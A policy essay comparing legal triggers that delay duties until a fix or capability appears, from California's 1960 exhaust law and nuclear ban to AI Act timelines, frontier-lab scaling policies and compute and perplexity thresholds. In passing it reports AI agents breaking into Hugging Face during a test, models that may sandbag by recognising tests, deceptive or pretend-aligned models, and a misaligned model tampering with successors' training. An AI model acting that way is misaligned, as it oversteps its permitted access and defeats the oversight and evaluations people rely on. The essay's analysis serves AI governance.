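California's Motor Vehicle Pollution Control Act of 1960 created a state board to test exhaust devices. Once the board had approved at least two, carmakers had about a year to fit one to new cars. Requiring two presumably kept a single manufacturer from getting a monopoly. The Act had no backstop date, so if the board never approved a second device, carmakers would not have to fit any.

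The large carmakers knew the most about engines, and they would also have to put a device on every car they sold in California. In early 1964 they told the state that they could not have exhaust controls ready before the 1967 model year. In June the board approved four devices, all developed by independent companies, and this approval made controls compulsory for 1966 models. By August the carmakers had announced that they could meet the 1966 date with their own systems.

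In a 1969 lawsuit, the Justice Department alleged that the carmakers had agreed to share pollution patents without royalties, so that no company could gain much by inventing something first. It also alleged that they had agreed to try to delay exhaust controls in California until 1967, although they could have fitted them a year earlier. The case was settled without testing these allegations, but the 1960 Act did give the carmakers a motive to delay, because they paid nothing until devices were approved.

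The independent companies helped the state but got little in return, because the carmakers met the requirement with engine adjustments and air pumps instead of buying the approved devices. Other outside inventors could see this. A law that relies on outsiders to trigger a requirement should probably also give them a way to earn money from doing so, such as a prize or a guaranteed purchase.

### The EU ties its AI duties to standards, then unties them

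The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, with the technical standards running late, the Commission's proposal made the start depend on a decision by the Commission that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available. The duties would then apply six months later to listed uses such as recruitment, and twelve months later to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The backstop dates were 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. For the applicant screener, this meant:

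start date = the earlier of (Commission decision + 6 months) and 2 December 2027

A decision after 2 June 2027 would therefore not have affected the screener. The Commission would also have had some control over the evidence, because its own guidelines could be among the measures it was judging for adequacy.

Businesses disagreed about the link to standards. Niestadt reports that SME United, which represents small firms, called the link necessary because its members need standards and official guidance before they can comply. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the duties to start a full year after the standards. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, preferred fixed dates. BEUC and several campaign groups objected to the delay itself.

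The Council chose fixed dates in March 2026, and Parliament's two lead committees did the same by 101 votes to 9. Both used the Commission's backstop dates. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 contains these dates, and its preamble tells the Commission to have the supporting measures in place in time, to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. That was six days before the duties would have started.

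Replacing the Commission's flexible condition with fixed dates could only have made the duties start later. Under the Commission's version, they could have begun before December 2027 but not after it. If the Commission had confirmed on 1 December 2026 that adequate support was available, suppliers of applicant screeners would have had to comply from 1 June 2027. The fixed dates gave companies more than a year's notice instead of six months, and removed their reason to lobby the Commission over whether its guidelines were adequate.

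The extra months can also have lasting effects. A system already on the market when the duties start does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly. If one unit is sold in time, the same exemption applies to all later units of that type and model. A supplier that sold its first screener in November 2027 could keep selling an unchanged version for years. The Commission estimated that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did no separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were technical.

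Neither version depends on whether debiasing works. A standard can specify how suppliers should measure and document bias even if no method removes it. The duty to take "appropriate" measures will be as ambiguous in December 2027 as it was before.

### Waiting until software can do the compliance work

In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, O'Keefe and Frazier (2026) propose a readiness condition based on cost. They expect AI systems to become able to do much of the work of complying with AI laws, such as evaluating models, writing transparency reports and watching for incidents. A legislature could pass a law now with an "automatability trigger", which would put the law into effect only when software can do most of this work cheaply. The two usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they present the trigger as a way to ease the tradeoff between acting too early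 and acting too late.

Their example is a bill that would fine anyone who exported the weights of certain models without authorisation. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. The bill covers models that cost more than $10 million in computing to train and that would make someone without advanced training in synthetic biology 50% more likely to engineer a pathogen successfully, or would halve the cost of doing so. Human experts currently do much of the testing for this by hand, which burdens small developers more than large ones.

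Under the sample clause, the bill takes effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determines, "in their reasonable discretion", that an automated system exists that meets these requirements:

- It can determine whether the bill covers a given model.
- It wrongly flags no more than 1% of the models that the bill does not cover, and misses no more than 1% of those it does.
- Every company subject to the bill can use it on fair terms, for no more than $10,000 per evaluation.
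- It produces a summary that a person can easily interpret and review.

The numbers are placeholders that a legislature could change. At these values, an evaluation would cost at most 0.1% of what the developer had spent on computing. Most proposals limit the cost of compliance by exempting smaller developers, but this one would limit it for everybody. It would also give software companies reason to expect a market for such tools.

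The 1% error rates would be good enough for a first screening. Suppose the tool examines 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. It would probably catch all 10 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 990. Experts could then check about 20 models by hand instead of 1,000.

It would be much harder to show that a tool had reached those error rates. By the arithmetic used earlier for planted mechanisms, the tool would have to identify 299 dangerous models without a miss, and officials would have to know beforehand that each model could help an amateur engineer a pathogen. Such models would have to be common by then, or somebody would have to build hundreds of them for the test. O'Keefe and Frazier add that a malicious developer could use the finished tool to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

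O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that the trigger may start a law too late if dangerous capabilities arrive before the software that automates compliance. Their sample clause needlessly increases this risk because it has no backstop date and sets no deadline for the Secretary's decision. A Secretary who disliked the law could leave it dormant by never looking for a suitable tool.

A backstop date would limit the delay. From 2029, say, developers would have to use human experts if no tool had qualified. That would bring back the cost the trigger was designed to avoid, but the government could subsidise testing for small developers, as O'Keefe and Frazier suggest it might do for the automated tool. This kind of trigger also doesn't help with duties that software cannot make cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier's examples are physically guarding a data centre and waiting six months before releasing a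 model's weights.

### Nuclear bans and the missing waste site

In 1976 California banned new nuclear power plants until there was a way to dispose of their waste. The state's Energy Commission cannot certify a plant until it finds that the federal government has approved a demonstrated technology for disposing of high-level waste. A disposal site need not be open yet. The commission must report its finding to the legislature, and either house can reject it within 100 legislative days. A companion law sets a similar condition for reprocessing spent fuel.

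The utility PG&E challenged the ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but the Court accepted that California had an economic reason for the ban, since a plant with nowhere to send its waste could run up unpredictable costs.

The Energy Commission has never made the finding. According to *AB 2647* (2026), a staff analysis by the California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, the federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel from power plants by 1998. Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the permanent site, but technical, legal and management problems held up the project, and the country still has no repository for this waste. California was right to worry about the cost, since the federal government has paid utilities more than $10 billion in damages for failing to take their fuel.

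It is hard to say how much the ban changed. American utilities later cancelled every reactor they ordered in the late 1970s, including those in states without a ban, so California might have built few or none anyway. The ban also exempted some plants that companies had already planned. One of them, Diablo Canyon, still generates almost 9% of the electricity produced in the state, and its waste also has no permanent disposal site.

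The ban did affect what officials studied. In 2021 state agencies published scenarios for reaching 100% clean electricity by 2045. Lisa Calderon, a member of the state Assembly, says the agencies left nuclear power out of their modelling because of the ban, even though nuclear power met the legal definition of clean energy. Legislators therefore lacked some of the evidence they needed to judge whether the ban still made sense.

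Calderon introduced AB 2647 in 2026. After a major amendment in April, the bill ordered a study of advanced nuclear technology, including any recommended changes to the ban, according to the Assembly Committee on Utilities and Energy's *AB 2647* (2026). Opponents complained that the study was likely to be biased and incomplete. The Assembly approved the final version by 71 votes to 1 and the governor signed it on 30 September, according to the bill tracker GovBuddy's *Assembly Bill No. 2647* (2026). The act adds a section about the study to state law and does not lift the ban.

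Other states have removed such conditions even though they had not been met. New Jersey repealed a requirement that its environmental commissioner find the proposed method of waste disposal safe before permitting a nuclear plant. Wisconsin repealed its ban in 2016 and West Virginia in 2022, and in 2017 Kentucky began accepting a plan for storing the waste instead of requiring permanent disposal. The United States had no permanent repository in any of those years. Legislators acted for other reasons, including rising demand for electricity and concern about carbon emissions.

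They may have been right to do so, since plants have kept spent fuel in steel and concrete casks for decades. But a company that wants to escape a ban of this kind can lobby the legislature instead of working on the technical problem, and in several states lobbying has turned out to be quicker.

### A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people at almost all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known AI researchers.

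The Statement is about thirty words long and was not written as a statute. A legislature enacting it would have to add most of the details that California's nuclear law spells out. It would need to say who counts as a scientist, how many of them have to agree, and who declares that they have. If the law required 90 members of a panel of 100 to agree, any 11 could keep the ban in place. Because AI researchers disagree so much about risk, the ban could last a very long time.

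Many signatories would regard this as the correct result, because a mistake with superintelligence might be impossible to undo. A harder problem is that researchers may be unable to produce the evidence. They can test methods of control on weaker systems, but a sceptic can always answer that a far more capable system might behave differently, and the ban would prevent anyone from building one to find out. If the scientists on the panel thought this way, the condition could never be met. The ban would then be permanent, and it would be more honest for the legislature to debate it as a permanent ban.

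Public support is easier to measure, through surveys or a referendum, but also easier to influence with money. AI companies have large advertising budgets and a billion or more users, so a drafter might want the scientific finding to come before any campaign to win over the public.

| Rule | What it waits for | Who decides | Evidence | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's 1960 car law | Two approved exhaust devices | State pollution board | The board's tests | Cars go without devices |
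| Commission's 2025 proposal | Support for compliance | European Commission | Standards, specifications or guidelines it finds adequate | Duties start on the backstop dates |
| Automatability trigger | Cheap compliance software | US Secretary of Commerce | Error rates, price and availability | The law never takes effect |
| California's nuclear ban | A way to dispose of waste | State Energy Commission, unless the legislature objects | Federal approval of a demonstrated technology | The ban continues |
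| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support | Not specified | Not specified | The ban continues |

### Who gains by waiting

When a legal duty starts only once a tool is ready, the companies it will bind gain from each year of delay. Suppose bias correction would cost a screener supplier $20 million a year, and its engineers could finish a working method in one year. If the law has no backstop date and the supplier can keep the method secret for another nine years, it saves $180 million. With a backstop date three years from now, it saves only $40 million. The saving is the yearly cost multiplied by the time between the method being ready and the backstop date, so an early backstop leaves little to gain from secrecy.

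Outsiders can end the wait for a technical fix, as they did in California in 1964, if they can do the research. For interpretability research, they need the frontier developer's permission, and the developer would have a financial reason to refuse if its duty began only when a fix was ready.

When a ban lasts until a technical fix is ready, companies want the fix soon. If the approval requirement costs an agent's developer $500 million a year in lost business, research that ends the requirement a year earlier is worth $500 million to the developer. A certificate for research that has not succeeded is worth just as much, so the risk of certifying a failed fix is greatest under this kind of rule. The developer will contact the regulator every week, and probably nobody will argue the other side.

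The research may also not happen because each company hopes that another will pay for it. Suppose the ban costs each of five developers $500 million a year, and an $800 million research programme would end it a year sooner. Together they would gain $2.5 billion. But if a certificate lifts the ban for the whole industry, a developer that pays for the programme alone spends $800 million to gain $500 million, so it makes more sense for each to wait.

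A certificate that covers only the applicant's own model avoids this, because the developer that does the research can sell unsupervised agents while its rivals cannot. But that developer then has a reason to keep its method secret, which is bad for safety if the method works. The regulator could make publishing the method a condition of the certificate, perhaps after a year's head start.

These incentives don't help when the people who want the ban lifted cannot produce the fix. California's utilities could not open a federal waste repository, however much they wanted to build reactors. Anyone who opposed nuclear power on other grounds, such as the risk of accidents, had an extra reason to oppose every proposed waste site. An interpretability condition is better in this respect because frontier developers have the models, staff and money to work on it, though they may still not succeed.

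### When the promise of a fix is enough

Politicians and companies can put off action because they expect a technical fix, even if no law mentions one. In climate policy, researchers call this mitigation deterrence. Many scenarios for limiting global warming assume people will remove large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later this century, for example by planting forests or filtering the air with machines. The more removal a government expects, the more it can emit now and still appear to be on course. If the removal turns out not to happen, the extra carbon dioxide will already be in the atmosphere.

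Duncan McLaren, a British researcher, tried to estimate the size of the effect in *Quantifying the Potential Scale of Mitigation Deterrence from Greenhouse Gas Removal Techniques* (2020). He considered three ways it could happen:

| How removal could weaken emission cuts | Extra carbon (billion tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Planned removal replaces cuts and then fails | 50–229 |
| Removal has side effects, such as captured carbon dioxide being used to extract more oil | 25–134 |
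| The mere hope of removal leads people to cut less | 182–297 |

Burning fossil fuels releases about 10 billion tonnes of carbon a year, so the last row is equivalent to 18 to 30 years of current emissions. McLaren put the combined effect at up to 1.4°C of additional warming. He called the estimate preliminary, and it depends heavily on assumptions about how governments and companies would react. Experiments on individuals are less alarming. In a 2017 American study, people who read about carbon removal saw climate change as less of a threat, which somewhat reduced their support for cutting emissions. Other experiments have found little effect.

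Governments should still fund carbon removal, since they will probably need some of it. McLaren and several colleagues have recommended separate targets for cutting emissions and for removing carbon, so that a government cannot use a hoped-for success in one to excuse a failure in the other. The European Climate Law similarly limits how much carbon removal can count towards the EU's 2030 target, to 225 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

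AI developers make promises of this kind too. In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay he supported laws that would make companies disclose their safety practices. But a legislator who read the research goal as a forecast could easily have decided that rules for autonomous agents should wait two years.

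The equivalent of separate targets would be a rule that a developer's safety plan can rely only on methods that already work. The plan could describe the developer's interpretability research, but the developer would still have to show that the agent was safe enough without relying on that research. Otherwise, a person would have to keep approving the agent's steps.

### Choosing a condition for the screener and the agent

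It would have been unreasonable for California to ban new cars in 1960 until somebody invented an exhaust device, because millions of people needed cars and had no good substitute. A duty that starts only when a technical fix is ready makes sense when people would be worse off without the product than with an unimproved one. An AI system that reads chest scans in a region with no radiologists might be a similar case.

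The applicant screener is different because people can read applications. In the invented figures used earlier, a biased screener causes a loss of 12 if debiasing fails, and human readers cause a loss of 3. Suppose these losses build up evenly over ten years, and the law starts a duty when debiasing works or on a backstop date T years from now, whichever comes first. If debiasing fails, employers use biased screeners for T years and human readers for the rest:

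loss = (12T + 3(10 − T)) / 10 = 3 + 0.9T

A backstop date after three years gives a loss of 5.7. If parliament then postpones it by another three years, as the EU's legislators postponed theirs by sixteen months, the loss rises to 8.4. Without a backstop date, the loss is the full 12. The conditional rule had a loss of 4, which the waiting duty can match only if the backstop date comes within about 13 months.

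The calculation also assumes that employers have to return to human readers on the backstop date if no screener passes. If the law had required only "appropriate measures" from that date, the loss would have stayed close to 12. A backstop date is only useful if it starts a duty that companies can meet without the fix.

For the agent, a duty to use interpretability tools "once available" would be worse still, since the agent would work unsupervised in the meantime and might do something irreversible. The legislature should use a ban that lifts. A clause might read:

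"A person shall approve each consequential step that an agent takes, until the regulator certifies that an interpretability method reliably finds hidden mechanisms in the agent's model. The regulator shall decide within six months of receiving a complete application. If it does not decide by then, the requirement continues, and the developer may ask a court to order a decision."

The six-month limit is meant to stop a regulator that is short of staff or afraid of criticism from leaving an application unanswered for years. Some licensing laws deal with this by treating silence as approval. Approving an AI agent that way would be reckless, because the applications that take longest are likely to have the most doubtful evidence.

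The clause should also let developers run the agent unsupervised on test systems with no connection to the outside world. Otherwise the ban would make it harder to collect the evidence needed to lift it. California's agencies created a milder version of this problem when they left nuclear power out of their scenarios.

The ban should not have a backstop date, meaning a date on which it ends regardless of the evidence. Such a date would give developers the same choice that carmakers had in the 1960s, and some would find it cheaper to wait than to do the research.

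## Duties triggered by what a model can do

The clause requiring a person to approve an agent's steps would cover every agent from the day it took effect, including one that can do little more than book meeting rooms. A legislature could exempt weak agents with a capability threshold, which starts a duty once a model can do something dangerous or exceeds a proxy measure, such as a set amount of training compute.

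AI companies tried tying safeguards to a model's capabilities before governments did. A company promises that if a model has capability X, safeguard Y will be in place, and that it will delay the model's development or release if the safeguard isn't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these "if-then commitments" in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, explained them in a primer for the Carnegie Endowment (2024).

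### From a test result to a decision

Karnofsky's main example is a model that can talk a novice through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He imagines a malicious person who has a college education but no relevant expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe, for instance more than 10%.

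A company with such a model may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice. It must also store the weights where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal them. If it cannot do both, it must not release or keep the model. In practice, the company would probably have to pause earlier, when its tests showed a model getting close to this capability.

Evaluators cannot directly test whether a model would help a novice build a weapon, because they would have to ask volunteers to build one. They can instead give novices similar laboratory tasks with a harmless organism, or let novices message a human expert and turn the conversations into test questions for the model. The cheapest and most common tests just ask the model about biology and chemistry. Answering such questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that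 answers badly is probably not dangerous, but one that answers well might be.

Companies therefore need a safety margin. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test its models whenever their effective compute, meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, had risen fourfold. It also planned a sixfold buffer between the level that would trigger a warning in testing and the level it considered dangerous. If the estimates were right, a model that passed one test could not become dangerous before the next, because the buffer was larger than the interval between tests. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

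### OpenAI's Astra crosses a threshold

OpenAI went through these steps in public in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI may not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a Critical model, it must do the same during development, whether or not it plans a release. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

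On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached this level. It paused any work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI was already dealing with an incident from July, when agents running on another of its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

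Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results, on the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The company was also adding monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored.

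The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

The commitment seems to have had some effect, since OpenAI delayed valuable work and used a lot of computing power on safeguards. But OpenAI also decided whether Astra had crossed the threshold, which safeguards it needed and whether they worked. The published standard, "sufficiently minimized," sets no numerical limit. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If refusals were the only safeguard and attempts were independent, an attacker who tried ten times would succeed at least once with probability 1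 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. OpenAI also filters content and monitors risky accounts, among other safeguards, so the real figure should be lower.

Engineers also knew how to build most of what Astra needed. They isolated networks, extended monitoring and trained the model to refuse more requests, and much of this took weeks. If the required safeguard had been a reliable way to read Astra's intentions, they could not have built it in August. OpenAI wrote that its monitoring could not replace good alignment as models became more capable.

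The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different weakness. Astra was the first model OpenAI classified as Critical, so the agents that broke in ran on a model below that level, to which the framework's strictest duties during development did not yet apply. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company is now rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023.

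### What happened to the promises to pause

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. Its original wording, as quoted by PC Gamer, required the company "to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

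The policy did lead to stronger safeguards. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model would significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, so it activated the protections it had promised for that case. But eight days earlier it had narrowed those protections, so that the security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model. Anthropic argued that such theft had little to do with the danger, since weapons makers were more likely to get around a released model's safeguards than to steal a model. That may be right, but outsiders can't easily trust a safeguard that a company can redefine shortly before it has to apply it.

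In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reports an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The current policy argues that if one developer stops and others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises to delay in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models:

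- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

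In a close race with one careless company, neither promise applies. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that the company did not lower any of its existing protections. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments.

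OpenAI weakened its promise earlier. Its 2023 framework allowed it to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that under the revised version OpenAI would consider releasing a high-risk model after taking appropriate steps to reduce the danger, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released something similar. Google DeepMind had promised less from the start. In 2024 it wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would put development or release on hold "or implement additional protocols", which left it free to continue.

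Karnofsky had expected this problem. In his primer, he suggested that voluntary commitments include an escape clause in case a developer outside the system is close to building a more capable model, and he warned that such commitments will not stop companies from racing in the long run. He thought governments would eventually have to enforce the rules. Anthropic's argument for dropping its pause is also an argument for a law, because a law can stop all the competitors in its jurisdiction at once.

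*Retroactive if-then commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes a test of whether companies have moved their thresholds. The test is to imagine what commitment a careful person would have written in 2020, and the post suggests a pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to be aligned. It concludes that companies should stop, because models have since done these things or come close and nobody knows the right safeguard.

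Anthropic would probably reply that early thresholds were guesses. In 2024 it removed the automatic consequences from a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive without human help, because it no longer thought this ability, at the level first considered, needed stronger safeguards. Researchers should be able to correct a bad guess. But a company that finds a threshold inconvenient will make the same argument, so someone outside the company should approve the change.

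### Compute and revenue in the law

Before training a model, a developer can calculate how much compute the training will use, but no one can yet test what the finished model can do. Legislators have therefore mostly used compute to trigger duties, measuring it by the number of arithmetic operations in training. The thresholds below come from the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* and the duties mainly from CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Both organisations are Washington think tanks.

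| Law | Compute threshold | Company size | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Any | Assess and reduce serious risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | At least $500 million in revenue for the strictest duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Similar to California |
| Illinois's SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations | As in California | Similar, plus independent audits |

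In the European Union, a model that crosses the threshold is only presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer can try to show that it is less capable than the most advanced models, and the European Commission can designate a smaller model it considers dangerous. The American laws have a firmer threshold and cover fewer models.

None of the three state laws makes a developer stop when it lacks an adequate safeguard. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS finds no shutdown requirement of this kind in the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan. The laws that passed require safety plans and incident reports, which a developer can produce whether or not alignment research succeeds. The public gets information about the danger but may get little protection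 if the developer's own plan is weak.

The revenue test exempts universities and start-ups, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A new company could raise $3 billion from investors, train one of the most capable models in the world and have no sales. It would avoid the strictest state duties until the model began to earn money. An early version of the RAISE Act also had a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which would have covered this company. New York removed that threshold in March 2026 to match California's wording. It also removed coverage of distilled models, which are smaller models trained on the output of larger ones.

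*Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on SB 53, lists which companies to cover as one of the choices California must make as it implements the law.

### How a fixed number goes out of date

The threshold of 10²⁶ operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, issued when no model on the market had crossed it. According to the Center for Data Innovation, Grok 3 became the first to cross it in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, so a category meant for a handful of systems would nearly double every year.

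Meanwhile, developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor g each year, then after t years

compute needed = original compute / gᵗ

If g = 3, an ability that once took 10²⁵ operations takes 10²⁵/27, or about 3.7 × 10²³, after three years. In 2024 Epoch AI's researchers estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which makes g about 2.8. Their range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which puts g between about 1.8 and 5.3 for that period. The rate may have changed since then.

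| Yearly improvement (g) | Compute needed after three years, starting from 10²⁵ |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 8 × 10²² |

Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10²⁷ operations. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, developers could produce that ability with less than 10²⁶ operations after about 2.1 years, and the American laws would no longer cover it. The European threshold would cover it for about 4.2 years. Distillation could shorten both periods, because a small model can acquire much of a larger model's ability without a large training run of its own. Newer models also do much of their computing while answering a question, which a threshold based on training compute does not count.

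This became a dispute in the EU in 2026. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the European threshold within months. Experts and member governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but it had not committed to doing so. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the threshold without new legislation, and mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons. SB 53 provides only for a yearly review of its definitions.

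Whether an update should raise or lower the threshold depends on which models the law is meant to cover. If it is meant to cover the few most advanced models, the threshold has to rise as training runs grow. If it is meant to cover every model that can help a novice make a weapon, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve, even though the law will then cover more companies every year. A legislature that raises the threshold to reduce paperwork will also exempt some models that are as dangerous as those it originally meant to regulate.

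The AI Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models. Under a purely relative definition, the duties attached to a model would end once enough better models existed, even though a terrorist could still use it. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write and regularly update a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would fit the purpose better than counting operations. A compute threshold could still determine which models a developer has to test, if it were low enough to include efficient ones, and the test results would determine which models need safeguards.

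### What capability tests miss

A threshold based on ability needs tests that can detect the ability. Success on a test is strong evidence, since a model that breaks into a well-defended computer has shown that it can. Failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the ability, the testers may have used the wrong prompt, or the model may have recognised the test and done badly on purpose. Karnofsky recommends giving experienced testers time, tools and the chance to fine-tune the model, but doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous ability completely.

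The trigger for a duty should not require proof that a model is dangerous. OpenAI with Astra and Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 both applied safeguards when they could not rule out danger. A law could adopt the same rule by requiring the developer to show that its model is below the threshold. If the tests are poor, the safeguards would then apply to more models than necessary.

Models can also become more capable after testing if a developer connects them to new tools, trains them further, or lets them work on a problem for longer. Anthropic's 2024 policy called for a new assessment after six months of such improvements had accumulated. The interval had been three months, but Anthropic found that this led its staff to run frequent tests at the expense of thorough ones. A calendar interval is also a weak guide to when a model needs retesting if progress is uneven. A legislature could instead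 require a new test before any change that gives an agent more access or more time to work alone.

Developers use models internally long before customers see them, so a duty that starts at release may come too late. The Hugging Face agents did their damage during an internal test. Anthropic's policy says a misaligned model could soon do the most lasting harm inside AI companies, because it might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The trigger for an autonomous agent should therefore apply as soon as the model can run programs on company systems.

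Some abilities are hard to define. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that its threshold for models that automate AI research "has proven difficult to operationalize". The threshold is crossed if the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed and automation plausibly explains much of the increase. In the policy's illustration, computing grows threefold in a year and algorithms improve threefold, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the speed would mean two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the second condition is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other sources of progress slow down enough to leave the overall rate unchanged.

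### Limits on how well a model predicts text

In late 2026 the leading companies began discussing limits they could share. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a measure on 22 November. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up.

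Pachocki's measure is perplexity. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Suppose it gives probability pᵢ to each piece that actually comes next, in a text of N pieces. Its loss and perplexity are

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives each correct piece of text a probability of one in ten, its perplexity is 10 and its loss is about 2.30. If its predictions improve to one in eight, perplexity falls to 8 and loss to about 2.08. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most modern AI methods draw on the intelligence a model gains by learning to predict text, so a measure of prediction tracks progress better than separate tests do. He published OpenAI's figures although they would help its competitors.

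Perplexity has some advantages as a trigger. A developer can measure it with little compute on any model that has finished pretraining, and the result is a single number. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a compute threshold misses. A developer that learns to reach the same perplexity with a third of the compute still reaches the perplexity threshold.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures too and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to relying on perplexity. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where models learn much of what makes them useful at coding or science. Kaplan also considers perplexity easy to game, and warns that a limit would push companies to do more reinforcement learning instead. That would be unfortunate,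 because the Hugging Face incident had just led OpenAI to pause that kind of training.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on pretraining would miss. It compares open models that have the same underlying perplexity but were released at different times. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with an error range of 35% to 75%. If that held for the leading companies, two years under a fixed limit would still allow about a year of ordinary progress (between 8 and 18 months). Ivanov is unsure that it would hold. Companies that could no longer improve pretraining would probably put far more money into the methods that the limit doesn't cover.

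A regulator could make a perplexity threshold harder to game by choosing the test text and keeping it secret. Otherwise, a developer could stay above the threshold by training its model on less text of the kind used in the test, without making the model worse at writing code. Even with a secret text, perplexity would work better as an early warning alongside direct tests of dangerous abilities than as the only trigger.

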